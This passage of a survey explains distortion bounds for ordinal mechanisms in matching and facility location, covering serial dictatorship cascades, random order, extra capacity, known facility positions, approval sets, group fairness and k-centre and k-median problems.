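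Serial dictatorship never does worse than this. Suppose agent i chooses first and takes item t at distance m, while the best matching would have given t to agent j and item s to agent i. Agent j can take s instead, going by way of t and i:

d(j,s) ≤ d(j,t) + m + d(i,s).

OPT already includes d(j,t) and d(i,s), so the best matching for the agents who remain costs at most OPT + m. The distance m is itself at most OPT, because the first agent's favourite item is no farther away than s. The first choice therefore costs at most OPT, and the optimum for the rest is at most 2·OPT. By the same reasoning the second choice costs at most 2·OPT and leaves an optimum of at most 4·OPT. Over n choices, the total is at most

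(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1))·OPT = (2^n − 1)·OPT.

In the cascade, the optimum for the remaining agents really does double each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

### Choosing in a random order

RSD picks the first agent at random. The distances from all n agents to their favourite items add up to at most OPT, so the average value of m is at most OPT/n instead of OPT. This lowers the bound from 2^n − 1 to n.

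The proof is by induction on the number of agents. With one agent, RSD is optimal. Suppose that RSD's expected cost is at most n − 1 times the optimum whenever there are n − 1 agents. After the first of n agents has chosen, the others can be matched at a cost of at most OPT + m, so RSD's expected total is at most

m + (n − 1)·(OPT + m) = (n − 1)·OPT + n·m.

Averaged over the choice of the first agent, n·m is at most OPT, and the total is at most n·OPT.

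Most of the possible loss comes at the end. While k agents are waiting, one choice raises their optimum by a factor of at most 1 + 1/k on average, which is close to 1 when k is large. Adding up the steps shows that if RSD stops with k agents still unmatched, its expected cost so far is at most (n − k)/(k + 1) times the optimum for everyone. If it leaves out a tenth of the agents, this bound is less than 9 times the optimum, however many agents there are. Anari and colleagues proved in 2023 that leaving out any fixed share of the agents gives constant distortion.

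### Groups that grow

A random order nearly disarms the cascade with single agents. The agent at 4 has to leave only if the agents at 1, 2 and 4 choose in exactly that order, which has probability 1/6, and the agent at 8 has to leave only if all four choose from left to right, which has probability 1/24. The expected total is about

1 + 2·(1/2) + 4·(1/6) + 8·(1/24) = 3.

For a longer line it stays below 3.2, because the probabilities shrink much faster than the distances grow.

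Caragiannis and colleagues therefore replace the single agents with groups that grow along the line. They place one agent at 1, three at 2, 12 at 4, 48 at 8, and so on, so each new group quadruples the total number of agents. Every position has as many items as agents, except that the item for the agent at 1 is again at −ε.

The cascade passes through a group if the last agent to choose, among the group and everyone to its left, is a member of the group. That member finds the group's items gone, because an agent from the left has taken one of them, and moves on to the next position. Each of these agents is equally likely to choose last, and three quarters of them belong to the group, so the cascade passes each group with probability 3/4, independently of what happened before. Each further group doubles the length of the final trip and multiplies the chance of reaching it by 3/4, so the expected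 cost grows by a factor of 1.5. The number of agents grows by a factor of 4. The distortion is therefore at least of order n^0.29, where 0.29 is the logarithm of 1.5 to base 4.

With six groups there are 1,024 agents. The cascade runs all the way with probability (3/4)^5, about 24%, and then costs at least 63. The expected total is therefore at least 15 times the optimum, a lower bound still far below the upper bound of 1,024.

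The cumulative number of agents has to more than double from group to group. If it only doubled, the chance of passing each group would be 1/2, which would cancel the doubling of the distance. The 2016 version of the paper triples the number and proves a lower bound of n^0.26. The 2024 journal version uses the fourfold growth described here and reaches n^0.29. The gap between n^0.29 and n remained until 2026, when Charikar and colleagues raised the lower bound almost to n.

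### Truthfulness with two schools

Caragiannis and colleagues ask agents for their exact positions and treat truthfulness as the main restriction. For two schools with any number of places, serial dictatorship has a ratio of 3. They prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a lower ratio in this setting, even if it uses randomness and the reported positions.

They use the example behind the 3 − 2/n bound for rankings, with n − 1 places and n − 1 pupils at 0 and one pupil at 1, but put the last place just beyond 2. The pupil at 1 is now slightly nearer to the places at 0 than to the far one. If this pupil claimed to live at 0, all n reports would be identical, and a mechanism that treats identical reports alike would give the pupil the far place with probability 1/n. Requiring equal treatment loses no generality, because a mechanism can shuffle the pupils' names first. A truthful mechanism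 must not reward this lie, so it can give the pupil the far place with probability at most 1/n when the pupil reports honestly. As with rankings, the ratio then approaches 3 as n grows.

### More capacity than the optimum has

The four-agent cascade depends on every place being scarce. With a second place at position 2, the agents at 1 and 2 would both fit there, and the total would be 1. *Resource augmentation* generalizes this observation. The mechanism may use g times the capacity of every facility, but it is compared with the optimum for the original capacity. Researchers had long used this method for online algorithms. Caragiannis and colleagues brought it to mechanism design and found the exact worst ratio of serial dictatorship for every whole number g.

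| Capacity multiplied by | Worst ratio of serial dictatorship |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| 2 | log₂(n + 1) |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| g ≥ 3 in general | g/(g − 2) |

With 1,000 agents, doubling the capacity lowers the worst ratio from a number with 302 digits to about 10. This improves the ratio more than randomizing the order does, since the worst ratio of RSD without extra places is at least of order n^0.29.

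Caragiannis and colleagues derive these ratios by linear programming. *Resource Augmentation Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Online Transportation Problem* (Arndt, Ascher and Pruhs, 2023) gives a more elementary proof for g ≥ 3, and a simplified version takes a few lines. We treat a school with several places as several schools at the same point, so that each has one place in the optimum and g places for the mechanism. Let f(i) be the distance from agent i to the nearest school that still has a free place at the end. That school also had a free place when i chose, so i travelled at most f(i).

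Let s be the school that the best matching gives to i. If s has room at the end, f(i) is at most d(i,s). If s is full, g agents are there. Agent i could go to s, follow the trip of any one of them, p, back to where p started, and continue to the free place nearest to p:

f(i) ≤ d(i,s) + d(s,p) + f(p) ≤ d(i,s) + 2·f(p).

This holds for each of the g agents at s, so it also holds for their average, and f(i) is at most d(i,s) plus 2/g times the sum of their f-values. Now add this up over all agents i. Each agent p is at only one school, so f(p) appears at most once on the right. If F is the sum of all the f-values, then

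F ≤ OPT + (2/g)·F,

which gives F ≤ g/(g − 2)·OPT. The mechanism's total is at most F.

For g = 2 the two F terms cancel and the inequality gives no bound. An example with 15 agents shows why. There are 8 agents at position 1, 4 at position 2, 2 at position 4 and one at position 8. The original capacity is 8 places at −ε, 4 at position 2, 2 at position 4 and one at position 8, so the optimum is about 8. Doubling the capacity gives 8 places at position 2, 4 at position 4 and 2 at position 8. If the agents choose from left to right, each group except the last exactly fills the places at the next position. The 8 agents travel 1 each, the 4 agents 2 each and the 2 agents 4 each, and the last agent travels about 8 back to −ε. Every group adds about 8, so the total is about 32, which is log₂ 16 = 4 times the optimum. If the capacity triples instead, each group must be a third the size of the previous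 one to fill the next position exactly, while the distances still only double. Each group then adds two thirds of what the previous one added, and the ratio approaches 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3.

These figures are not comparable with a distortion, because the mechanism has more capacity than the optimum and can sometimes achieve a lower cost. Arndt and colleagues concede that tripling the capacity is a lot to ask. They interpret the result as showing that taking turns does reasonably well in easy cases, where tripling the capacity would reduce the optimal cost by at most a constant factor, as in a town whose car parks are not too full. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open how much extra capacity helps RSD.

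### Cars looking for a place to park

Serial dictatorship is also a well-known online algorithm. In *online metric matching*, the positions of the servers are known and requests arrive one at a time, like cars looking for parking spaces. The algorithm must immediately and permanently assign each request to a free server. The greedy algorithm chooses the nearest free server, as an agent does in serial dictatorship. Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs proved in 1993 that greedy's worst ratio is 2^n − 1, even on a line. If the requests arrive in random order, greedy is the same as RSD. Gairing and Klimm's *Greedy Metric Minimum Online Matchings with Random Arrivals* (2019) proves the same bounds for it, an upper bound of n and a lower bound of order n^0.29.

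Better online algorithms exist. The Permutation algorithm, also from 1993, tracks the best matching for the requests so far and sends each new request to the one server that this matching newly uses. Its ratio is 2n − 1, the best possible for a deterministic algorithm, as *A Robustified Greedy Algorithm for Online Transportation with Improved Competitive Guarantees* (2026) recounts. The best known ratio for a randomized algorithm is of order log² n. Arndt and colleagues describe another algorithm that needs only doubled capacity to achieve a constant ratio. It runs greedy but multiplies the distance to any car park more than half full by a constant, so that drivers start to avoid it before it fills up.

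None of these improvements carries over to rankings, because all the algorithms use numerical distances. An online algorithm has the distances for everyone who has arrived but no information about later arrivals, whereas an ordinal mechanism has everyone's list from the start but no distances. Greedy uses neither later arrivals nor numerical distances, so its bounds hold in both settings. The exponential bound depends on a carefully arranged line. Arndt and colleagues report that if requests and servers are spread uniformly at random over a circle, greedy's expected cost is at most about 2.3·√n times the expected optimum when n is large.

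## When the facilities' positions are known, 2018 to 2026

The cascade that makes serial dictatorship perform badly requires the items' positions to be hidden as well as the agents'. An education office knows where its schools are, even if it doesn't know where pupils live or what makes a school feel near to a family. Anshelevich and Zhu built a model on this observation in 2018 and published the journal version in 2021. In their model, the mechanism receives the distance between every pair of facilities, while the agents still submit only rankings. A metric is now consistent if it fits both the rankings and the public distances.

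The assumption that the facilities' positions are known suits shops and hospitals as well as schools. Anshelevich and Zhu also apply it to political candidates, whose positions one can estimate from voting records and public statements, while the voters' positions stay private.

### Moving each agent to a favourite facility

The mechanism treats each agent as if they were located at the facility they rank first. In this *projected* instance every distance is between two facilities, so all distances are known and the mechanism can run an ordinary full-information algorithm. It then assigns each agent to the facility the algorithm chose for them.

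In the four-agent cascade, the agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the items at 2, 4, 8 and −ε. The agents at 1 and 2 both rank the item at 2 first, so both of their copies are placed at 2, and the other copies are at 4 and 8. The best matching for the copies sends one of the two at 2 to the item at −ε and leaves the rest in place. The two copies are identical, so the mechanism may send either agent. The total distance is 1 + ε, which is optimal, if it sends the agent at 1, and 3 + ε if it sends the agent at 2. Unlike the total under serial dictatorship, the projection's total never exceeds 3 + ε on such a line, however long it is.

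The same factor of 3 holds in every metric. Suppose the full-information algorithm always returns a solution that costs at most β times the optimum. Let t(i) be agent i's favourite facility, M(i) the facility the mechanism assigns, and O(i) the facility in the best assignment. Agent i can reach M(i) by way of t(i):

d(i,M(i)) ≤ d(i,t(i)) + d(t(i),M(i)).

We add this up over all agents. No facility is nearer to i than t(i), so the terms d(i,t(i)) add up to at most OPT. The terms d(t(i),M(i)) add up to the cost of M in the projected instance, which is at most β times the cost of any other assignment there, including O. In O, the copy of agent i travels d(t(i),O(i)), which is at most 2·d(i,O(i)) by the triangle inequality, because t(i) is at least as near to i as O(i) is. The cost of O in the projected instance is therefore at most 2·OPT, and the mechanism's total cost is at most (1 + 2β)·OPT.

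With unlimited computing time, β is 1 and the distortion is 3. No deterministic mechanism can do better, because the example with two agents and two items fixes the items' positions and varies only the agents'. The example behind the lower bound of 3 − 2/n for randomised mechanisms also varies only the agents' positions. Randomising therefore barely reduces the distortion in large matching problems, even when the mechanism knows every item's position.

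The same proof works for problems other than matching. It allows any rules for a valid assignment that don't depend on the agents' positions. For example, schools may have maximum or minimum numbers of pupils, and two siblings may have to attend the same school. The proof also works for any objective that shares two properties with the total distance: the cost must not fall when someone's distance grows, and the cost of a sum of two lists of distances must be at most the sum of their costs (*subadditivity*). The largest single distance has both properties, so the distortion is also 3 when the goal is to minimise the longest journey.

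The method fails for the median journey, which is not subadditive. Suppose places X and Y are 2 apart and Z is 1,000 away. Agent c lives at Z and ranks it first. Agents a and b both rank X, then Y, then Z, but one lives at X and the other halfway between X and Y. If X goes to the agent who lives there, the three journeys are 0, 0 and 1, and the median is 0. If X goes to the other agent, they are 0, 1 and 2, and the median is 1. The rankings are the same whichever of the two lives at X, so no deterministic mechanism has a finite distortion.

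### Opening costs

In the *facility location* problem, the town may open as many sites as it likes, but each site has an opening cost. The aim is to minimise the opening costs plus the total distance. Rankings alone give no bound on how far the result is from the optimum. Suppose site X costs 1 to open, site Y costs a large amount C, and each site is the favourite of one agent. If the mechanism opens only one site, the sites may be so far apart that the other agent must travel much further than C. If it opens both, they may be next to each other, and the town has spent C for nothing. A mechanism that knows the distance between X and Y can distinguish these cases.

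With the distances between sites, the projection works as before, and it treats the two kinds of cost differently. Let the best solution have opening cost F and total distance D. In the projected instance its opening cost is still F, because moving the agents doesn't change the price of a building, while its total distance is at most 2D. The algorithm's solution there costs at most β(F + 2D). Moving the agents back to their true positions adds at most D, so the total is at most

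βF + (1 + 2β)·D.

The bound therefore multiplies the opening cost only by β, a factor that comes from limited computing time. If opening costs make up half of the optimal total and β is 1, the bound on the total cost is 2 instead of 3.

### The figures of 2018 and today's

By the theorem, every improvement in full-information algorithms gives a better ordinal mechanism. The table compares the polynomial-time figures from 2018 with those that follow from the best algorithms known in November 2026.

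| Problem | β in 2018 | Distortion in 2018 | β in 2026 | Distortion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One facility | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum-cost matching | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matching with the shortest longest journey | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Facility location | 1.488 | 3.976 | 1.463 | 3.93 |
| k-centre | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| k-median | 2.675 | 6.35 | 1.736 + ε | 4.47 + 2ε |

In *k-centre* and *k-median*, the town opens k sites. K-centre minimises the largest distance from any agent to their nearest open site, and k-median minimises the total distance. The factor of 5 for k-centre relies on a greedy 2-approximation that requires every agent to stand at a possible site. Agents may start elsewhere, but the projection moves each of them to a possible site. No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the factor of 2 unless P = NP.

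The k-median figure has changed most. The best β had fallen only from 2.675 to 2.613 before Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues (2025) reached 2 + ε for every ε > 0 in *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median*, bringing the distortion close to 5. In October 2026, several groups got below 2 within weeks of one another. Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) obtained 1.95 in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I*, and they report that OpenAI had announced an algorithm with factor 1 + 2/e + ε, about 1.736. With that factor, the distortion is 3 + 4/e, about 4.47, plus an arbitrarily small term.

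For k-median in general, 1 + 2/e is also the limit on the approximation factor of polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP. But in the projected instances every copy stands at a possible site, and when the agents' positions and the sites coincide, the known hardness bound is only 1 + 1/e (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics*). A better algorithm for this case might therefore lower the distortion further, though this method could not bring it below 3 + 2/e, about 3.74.

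For facility location, the 1.463 in the table comes from *Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdian and Mirrokni, 2026). In general metrics, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a lower factor unless P = NP. Applying the theorem to this algorithm gives factors of 3.93 for distances and 1.463 for opening costs, and either factor can be lowered by raising the other. The algorithm starts from a fractional solution, which may open half of one site and half of another. It converts this into a solution that opens only whole sites, then opens extra sites to shorten journeys. A parameter γ controls how many extra sites it opens, and the final solution costs at most γ times the fractional opening cost plus 1 + 2e^(−γ) times the fractional distance.

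These two factors are equal when γ is 1.463. With rankings, the factor on distance becomes 1 + 2·(1 + 2e^(−γ)), so the factors are equal when γ is about 3.17. If the fractional solution minimises the two costs with the matching weights, the distortion for facility location is at most 3.17 in polynomial time, close to the 3 that the theorem gives with unlimited computing time.

### One facility from top choices alone

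The projection uses only each agent's first choice. For a single library, the mechanism needs one vote per agent and the distances between sites. For each site, it adds up the distance to each agent's favourite site, and it builds the library at the site with the smallest total. Trying every site is fast, so β is 1 and the distortion is 3. Plurality Veto also achieves a distortion of 3 without knowing the distances, but it needs full rankings.

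The site with the fewest votes can win. Suppose three sites stand at 0, 4 and 10 on a line and receive 40, 25 and 35 votes. The sums are 450, 370 and 550 respectively, so the site at 4 wins.

Agents' top choices and a map of the sites are not enough if the town wants to keep the *median* agent's distance to the library small. In Anshelevich and Zhu's example, four sites each receive a quarter of the votes and the distances between them form a symmetrical pattern, so the mechanism has no basis for choosing among them. The median distance to the chosen site can then be 5 times the optimum. Agents' full rankings, together with each site's ranking of the other sites by distance, bring this down to 3 without requiring the exact distances between sites. The sites' rankings are available when, for instance, the candidates in an election also vote.

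A site W *covers* a site Y if there is a site P, possibly W itself, such that at least half of the agents prefer P to Y and W is no farther from Y than P is. Those agents live at least d(Y,P)/2 from Y, so the median distance to Y is at least d(Y,P)/2. Each agent's distance to W exceeds their distance to Y by at most d(W,Y), which is at most d(Y,P). The median distance to W is therefore at most 3 times the median distance to Y, so a site that covers all the others has distortion at most 3.

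Such a site always exists. Suppose instead that every site fails to cover some other site. Then we could walk from any site S₁ to a site S₂ that S₁ doesn't cover, then to a site S₃ that S₂ doesn't cover, and so on. Each site must lose to the next, since otherwise it would cover the next. More than half of the agents therefore prefer S₃ to S₂, and since S₁ doesn't cover S₂, S₁ must be farther from S₂ than S₃ is. The same argument applies at every step, so the distance between consecutive sites keeps shrinking. This is impossible, because finitely many sites have only finitely many distances between them.

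The same site also has distortion at most 3 for the largest distance and at most 5 for the total distance. So a town that cares about both the typical journey and the total can use one rule.

### What approval sets add

Since rankings and a map cannot give a bound below 3 for matching, a better one requires some information about how strong the preferences are. Gkatzelis and colleagues study *approval sets*. For a number α ≥ 1 that the designer chooses, each agent approves every facility that is at most α times as far away as the nearest one. If α is 2 and a pupil's nearest school is 3 kilometres away, the pupil approves every school within 6 kilometres. Agents don't have to report exact distances, but approving facilities is harder than ranking them because it requires judging a ratio. Facilities may have several places, and the total number of places equals the number of agents.

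A map alone gives no bound, since it contains no information about the agents. Approval sets alone give no bound either. Suppose there are four items, two agents live at item x and approve only x, and two live at item y and approve only y. No one approves the other two items, w and z, but the mechanism must still give them to two of the agents. Without a map, it cannot determine which of them is near x. If it gives w to an agent at x, w may lie right next to y, and z right next to x. That agent then travels almost the full distance from x to y, although the best matching has a total distance close to 0.

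Knowing the facilities' positions and each agent's approval set is enough to achieve a distortion of 1 + √2, about 2.41, in any metric. The mechanism defines the *virtual distance* from agent i to facility x as the distance from x to the nearest facility that i approves, which can be computed from this information. It returns the matching with the smallest total virtual distance. If α is 1, each agent approves only its favourite facility, apart from ties, and the mechanism is the projection of Anshelevich and Zhu, which places a copy of each agent at its favourite. For larger α, the distance to x is measured from whichever approved facility is nearest to x.

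The distortion is at most max{α, 2 + 1/α}. For each agent i, let y be the approved facility nearest to M(i), and z the approved facility nearest to O(i). Agent i can reach M(i) by way of y, so

d(i,M(i)) ≤ d(i,y) + d(y,M(i)).

The mechanism minimises the total virtual distance, so the sum of d(y,M(i)) over all agents is at most the sum of d(z,O(i)). The total distance is therefore at most the sum over all agents of d(i,y) + d(z,O(i)). Because i approves y, d(i,y) is at most α·d(i,t(i)). Two cases remain.

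- If agent i approves O(i), then z is O(i) itself and d(z,O(i)) is 0. What is left is at most α·d(i,t(i)), which is at most α·d(i,O(i)).
- If agent i does not approve O(i), then d(i,t(i)) is less than d(i,O(i))/α. Since z is the approved facility nearest to O(i), d(z,O(i)) is at most d(t(i),O(i)), and so at most d(i,t(i)) + d(i,O(i)). The sum is at most (1 + α)·d(i,t(i)) + d(i,O(i)), which is at most (2 + 1/α)·d(i,O(i)).

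A larger α makes the guarantee worse for agents who approve their optimal facility and better for those who don't. The bound is 3 for α = 1, 2.5 for α = 2 and 3 for α = 3. It is smallest when α = 2 + 1/α, which gives α = 1 + √2.

No deterministic mechanism with this information does better, even on a line. Suppose many agents all approve the same two facilities: x at 1, which has one place, and R at 2.41, which has places for about half of the agents. The remaining places are at L, just beyond −2.41. With α = 1 + √2, these approvals fit both agents at 0 and agents at 2, so everyone the mechanism sends to R may live at 0 and everyone it sends to L may live at 2. They then travel 2.41 and 4.41 respectively. Swapping the two groups would change these distances to 2.41 and 0.41, so the ratio of the totals is 6.83/2.83, which is again 2.41.

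With only two facilities, the bound falls to 2. If an agent approves only one of them, that one must be its favourite. This lowers the factor for agents who don't approve their optimal facility from 2 + 1/α to 1 + 2/α. At α = 2, this factor and the one for agents who do approve it are both 2.

### Adding rankings, on a line

On a line, rankings lower the bound further. The exact values for deterministic mechanisms are as follows.

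| Information about the line | Two facilities | Four or more facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Facility distances | no bound | no bound |
| Rankings, with or without facility distances | 3 | 3 |
| Approval sets and facility distances | 2 | 2.41 |
| Rankings and approval sets | 1.83 | 3 |
| All three | 1.83 | 2 |

For two facilities, Gkatzelis and colleagues use a priority rule. One facility, w, is the favourite of at least as many agents as it has places. Its places go first to agents who approve only w, then to those who approve both but rank w first. Everyone else goes to the other facility, z.

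To see why this works, compare the result with the best matching. The errors consist of pairs in which agent j has a place at w that should have gone to agent i, while i has j's place at z. If j approves only w, then d(j,w) is less than d(j,z)/α. Agent i can reach z by way of w and then j, so

d(i,z) + d(j,w) ≤ d(i,w) + 2·d(j,w) + d(j,z),

which is at most 1 + 2/α times the pair's optimal cost. This part doesn't need a line.

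Suppose i and j both rank w first and approve both facilities. On a line with w at 0 and z at 1, each agent is either between 1/(α + 1) and 1/2, or at −1/(α − 1) or further left. In the worst case j is at 1/2 and i is at −1/(α − 1), which gives a ratio of (3α − 1)/(α + 1). The two bounds meet at α = 1 + √2, where both equal 2√2 − 1, about 1.83. The rule doesn't use the distance between the facilities, and no deterministic mechanism can do better even if it has that distance.

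With three or more facilities, the mechanism needs to know only their order along the line. An optimal matching on a line can assign agents to places from left to right. The mechanism can infer most of the agents' order from the facilities' order and each agent's favourite, since an agent whose favourite is farther left also lives farther left. It can't determine the order among agents with the same favourite.

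The mechanism of Gkatzelis and colleagues scans the facilities from left to right and finds stretches in which all surplus agents must move in the same direction. There the priority rule decides which of the agents with the same favourite stay and which move on. The harder case is a group with the same favourite in which some members must move left and others right. A separate procedure sorts these agents by their approval sets and by which neighbouring facility each ranks second. With α = 3, the distortion is 2 throughout.

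No value of α guarantees a ratio below 2. If α is at least 3, the two-facility example gives a ratio of (3α − 1)/(α + 1), which is at least 2. If α is below 3, adjusting the positions of the facilities L, x and R in the earlier example to suit α gives a ratio of (5α + 1)/(3α − 1), which is more than 2. At α = 2, for instance, it is 2.2.

Without the order of the facilities, approval sets add nothing to rankings in the worst case. Suppose two agents at 0 rank four items x, y, z, w, and two agents at 1 rank them z, y, x, w. Item x is at 0, item z is at 1, and each agent approves only a favourite. The same rankings and approvals allow y to be next to x with w at 2, or next to z with w at −1. If the mechanism gives y to an agent at 1 and y is next to x, that agent travels about 1 and an agent at 0 travels 2 to w, for a total of about 3 when the optimum is about 1. If it gives y to an agent at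 0 and y is next to z, the total is again about 3 by symmetry. The best possible distortion for three facilities with rankings and approval sets is still open.

### Fairness between unknown groups

An assignment with a low total distance can still give one neighbourhood nearly all the long journeys. *Group-Fair Metric Distortion of Facility Assignment Problems* (Voudouris, 2026) divides the agents into k groups and judges an assignment by the total cost of its worst-off group. The mechanism is again given the facilities' positions and the agents' rankings, but not the group memberships. Agents may also care about their own group, so an agent's cost is their own distance plus λ times the average distance of the group's other members, for some λ between 0 and 1. A group's total cost is then (1 + λ) times its total distance, so λ cancels from every ratio of group costs.

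Because the groups are unknown, even a full-information algorithm loses a factor of k. Suppose k² agents live at 0, with k(k − 1) places at 0 and k places at 1. Some k agents have to travel to 1, and they may all belong to the same group, whose total distance is then k. Sending one member of each group would have given every group a total of 1. A minimum-cost matching always achieves this factor. Its worst-off group travels no farther than all its agents combined, and that combined distance is no more than in the fairest matching. There, each of the k groups travels at most OPT, so the total is at most k·OPT.

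When the rankings and the facilities' positions are known, the projection has distortion 2k + 1 in minimum-cost matching with k groups. Let g be the worst-off group. As before, each member's distance to the assigned place is at most the distance to a favourite place plus the distance from there to the assigned place. For the members of g, the distances to their favourites add up to at most the group's total in the fairest matching, which is at most OPT. The distances from favourites to assigned places are those in the projected instance. Over all agents, they add up to at most twice the total distance in the fairest matching, and so to at most 2k·OPT. This bound is better than the 3k obtained by applying the factor of 3 to all agents, because it counts the distances to favourites only for g.

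A ratio of 2k + 1 for k groups is the best possible for a deterministic mechanism. Suppose two groups have three members each, and there are four places at 0 and two at 1. All six agents submit the same list, with the places at 0 first. Whichever two agents the mechanism sends to 1, they may both live at 0 and belong to the same group, whose third member lives at 1/2. The other group also has two members at 0 and one at 1/2. The first group then travels 2.5 in total. Sending the two agents at 1/2 to the places at 1 would have given each group a total of 0.5, so the ratio is 5, which is 2k + 1 for k = 2. For ten groups, the bound is 21 with rankings and 10 with full information, so having only rankings slightly more than doubles the loss from not knowing the groups.

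The same method covers other assignment problems. With a β-approximate algorithm for the total distance, the distortion is at most βk with full information and 2βk + 1 with rankings. When the town chooses which sites to open, agents go to the nearest one and computing time is unlimited, the exact values are again k with full information and 2k + 1 with rankings.

Voudouris also considers the sum, over all groups, of each group's largest individual cost. Here λ no longer cancels. For matching with rankings and a map, the best distortion lies between 2(1 + λ)(k − 1) + 3 and (1 + λ)(2k + 1). The bounds agree when agents care only about their own distance (λ = 0). When they care equally about their own distance and the group's average (λ = 1), the bounds are 4k − 1 and 4k + 2.

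## Opening several facilities, 2021 to 2025

If a town has a map of the possible sites, it can use its residents' rankings to open k libraries so that either the largest distance from a resident to the nearest library (k-centre) or the total of these distances (k-median) is within a constant factor of the minimum. Without the map, rankings are enough to guarantee a constant factor for one library but not, in general, for several.

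Most of the papers assume that a library can be built at any agent's home, so every agent ranks all the others. An open site is called a *centre*, and the agents nearest to it form its *cluster*. The algorithms below depend on the centres' own rankings, which are available because the centres are agents too.

### Three centres for two pairs

Suppose a town may open three centres for four agents, who submit these lists:

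- a: b, c, d
- b: a, c, d
- c: d, b, a
- d: c, b, a

The agents form two pairs about 100 kilometres apart. The agents in one pair share a house, and those in the other live 10 kilometres apart. The best solution opens one centre at the shared house and one at each of the other two agents' homes, so nobody travels.

Suppose three centres must serve two pairs of people, a and b in one and c and d in the other. Rankings alone may not show which pair lives apart. The same rankings fit a line with a and b at 0 km, c at 100 and d at 110, and a line with a at 0, b at 10, and c and d at 110. Any mechanism that opens three centres leaves one pair with a single centre, and that may be the pair whose members live apart. Someone then travels 10 kilometres when the optimum is 0, so the ratio to the optimum is unbounded. Choosing the pair by coin toss lowers the expected distance only to 5 kilometres,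 so the ratio is still unbounded.

The same happens for every k above 3, because we can add remote agents who each need their own centre. Only one agent travels, so the total distance equals the largest distance, and the example rules out a bound for k-median as well as k-centre. *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (Pulyassary and Swamy, 2025) gives a four-agent example of this kind.

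No single ranking compares the distance between a and b with the distance between c and d, because the two pairs share no agent. The triangle inequality doesn't help, since the distance between the pairs puts no useful limit on the distances within them. With one centre, this comparison doesn't matter, because everyone travels to the same place.

### Two centres, and two accounts of 2-median

With two centres, rankings are enough to guarantee a distortion of at most 2 for the k-centre problem. The algorithm opens any agent's home, then the home of the agent whom the first one ranks last. Let R be the largest distance from an agent to their nearest centre in the best solution, which divides the agents into two clusters. Two members of the same cluster are at most 2R apart, because each lives within R of their centre. If the two open homes are in different clusters, everyone therefore has an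 open home within 2R. If they are in the same cluster, the second home is at most 2R from the first, and since nobody lives farther from the first home than the second agent does, everyone is within 2R of the first home.

The same two homes give a much weaker guarantee for the total distance. Each of the n agents travels at most 2R, and R is at most the minimum total distance, OPT, so the total is at most 2n·OPT.

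*The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris, 2022) proves a similar bound of 4n + 1 when agents and sites are separate. Its rule, PolarOpposites, opens the favourite site of an arbitrary agent i, then opens the site that i ranks lowest among the other agents' favourites.

The lower bound shows that the dependence on n is unavoidable. Its example has three sites and 101 agents. Fifty agents rank the sites X, Y, Z, another 50 rank them Y, X, Z, and one ranks them Z, Y, X.

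- X and Y may be at the same point, with the 100 agents there and the last agent at Z. Opening Z and either of the others then costs nothing, while leaving Z closed costs something. A mechanism with finite distortion must therefore always open Z.
- The lists also fit X at 0, Y at 1 and Z at 2, with every agent at their favourite site. Since the mechanism opens Z, it leaves X or Y closed, and 50 agents travel a distance of 1. Opening X and Y would have cost 1 in total.

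The ratio is 50, and with n agents it is (n − 1)/2, even for randomised mechanisms. Anshelevich and Zhu had proved a linear lower bound in 2018 with a similar example.

For 2-median, the best possible distortion grows in proportion to the number of agents, n, so no constant bounds it, but it is finite for any given n. Pulyassary and Swamy give a lower bound of order n for two centres and an unbounded ratio only for three or more. *Low-Distortion Clustering with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* (Burkhardt, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2024) instead states that an algorithm with bounded distortion is impossible even for 2-median, but the proofs support Pulyassary and Swamy's account.

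### When several sites count for each agent

A resident may care about more than the nearest site and want, for example, several parks within reach. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore define an agent's cost as the distance to the q-th nearest of the k open sites. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary k-median problem, and setting q = k makes the cost the distance to the farthest open site.

When each group of agents needs q sites of its own, the best possible distortion depends on how many groups the k sites can fully serve.

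| Value of q | Groups the sites can serve | Best possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to k/3 | 3 or more | unbounded |
| Above k/3, up to k/2 | 2 | of order n |
| Above k/2 | 1 | 3 (deterministic) |

The first two rows follow from the examples above, with q sites in place of each single site. Randomising does not improve either.

In the last row the problem reduces to choosing a single site. If q is more than half of k, any two agents i and j have at least one site in common among the q nearest to each of them in a set Y of k open sites. Call this site y. For any other set X of k sites, at least one of j's q nearest sites in X is no nearer to i than i's own q-th nearest, because only q − 1 sites can be nearer. Call that site x. Writing c for the cost of a set to an agent, we get

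c(i,X) ≤ d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y) + d(y,j) + d(j,x) ≤ c(i,Y) + c(j,Y) + c(j,X).

This is the triangle inequality applied to sets of sites instead of single sites. An agent's ranking of sites also determines a ranking of the sets, because comparing two sets only requires comparing the q-th nearest site in each. A town can therefore treat every set of k sites as one candidate and apply a voting rule with distortion 3.

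The drawback is the number of candidates. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 sites out of 50. Caragiannis and colleagues reduce the list to n candidates, namely each agent's k favourite sites. One of these sets always costs at most 3·OPT. To see this, let O be the best set, j the agent with the lowest cost for O, and C the k favourite sites of j. For every agent i,

c(i,C) ≤ c(i,O) + c(j,O) + c(j,C) ≤ 3·c(i,O),

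because j likes C at least as much as O, and j's cost for O is no higher than i's. A voting rule with distortion 3 then loses another factor of 3 at most, so the distortion is at most 9 in polynomial time. Any method of this type, which first draws up a short list and then votes on it, has a limit of about 5.2 unless P = NP. Random dictatorship avoids the long list altogether. It opens the k favourite sites of a random agent and has distortion at most 3 − 2/n.

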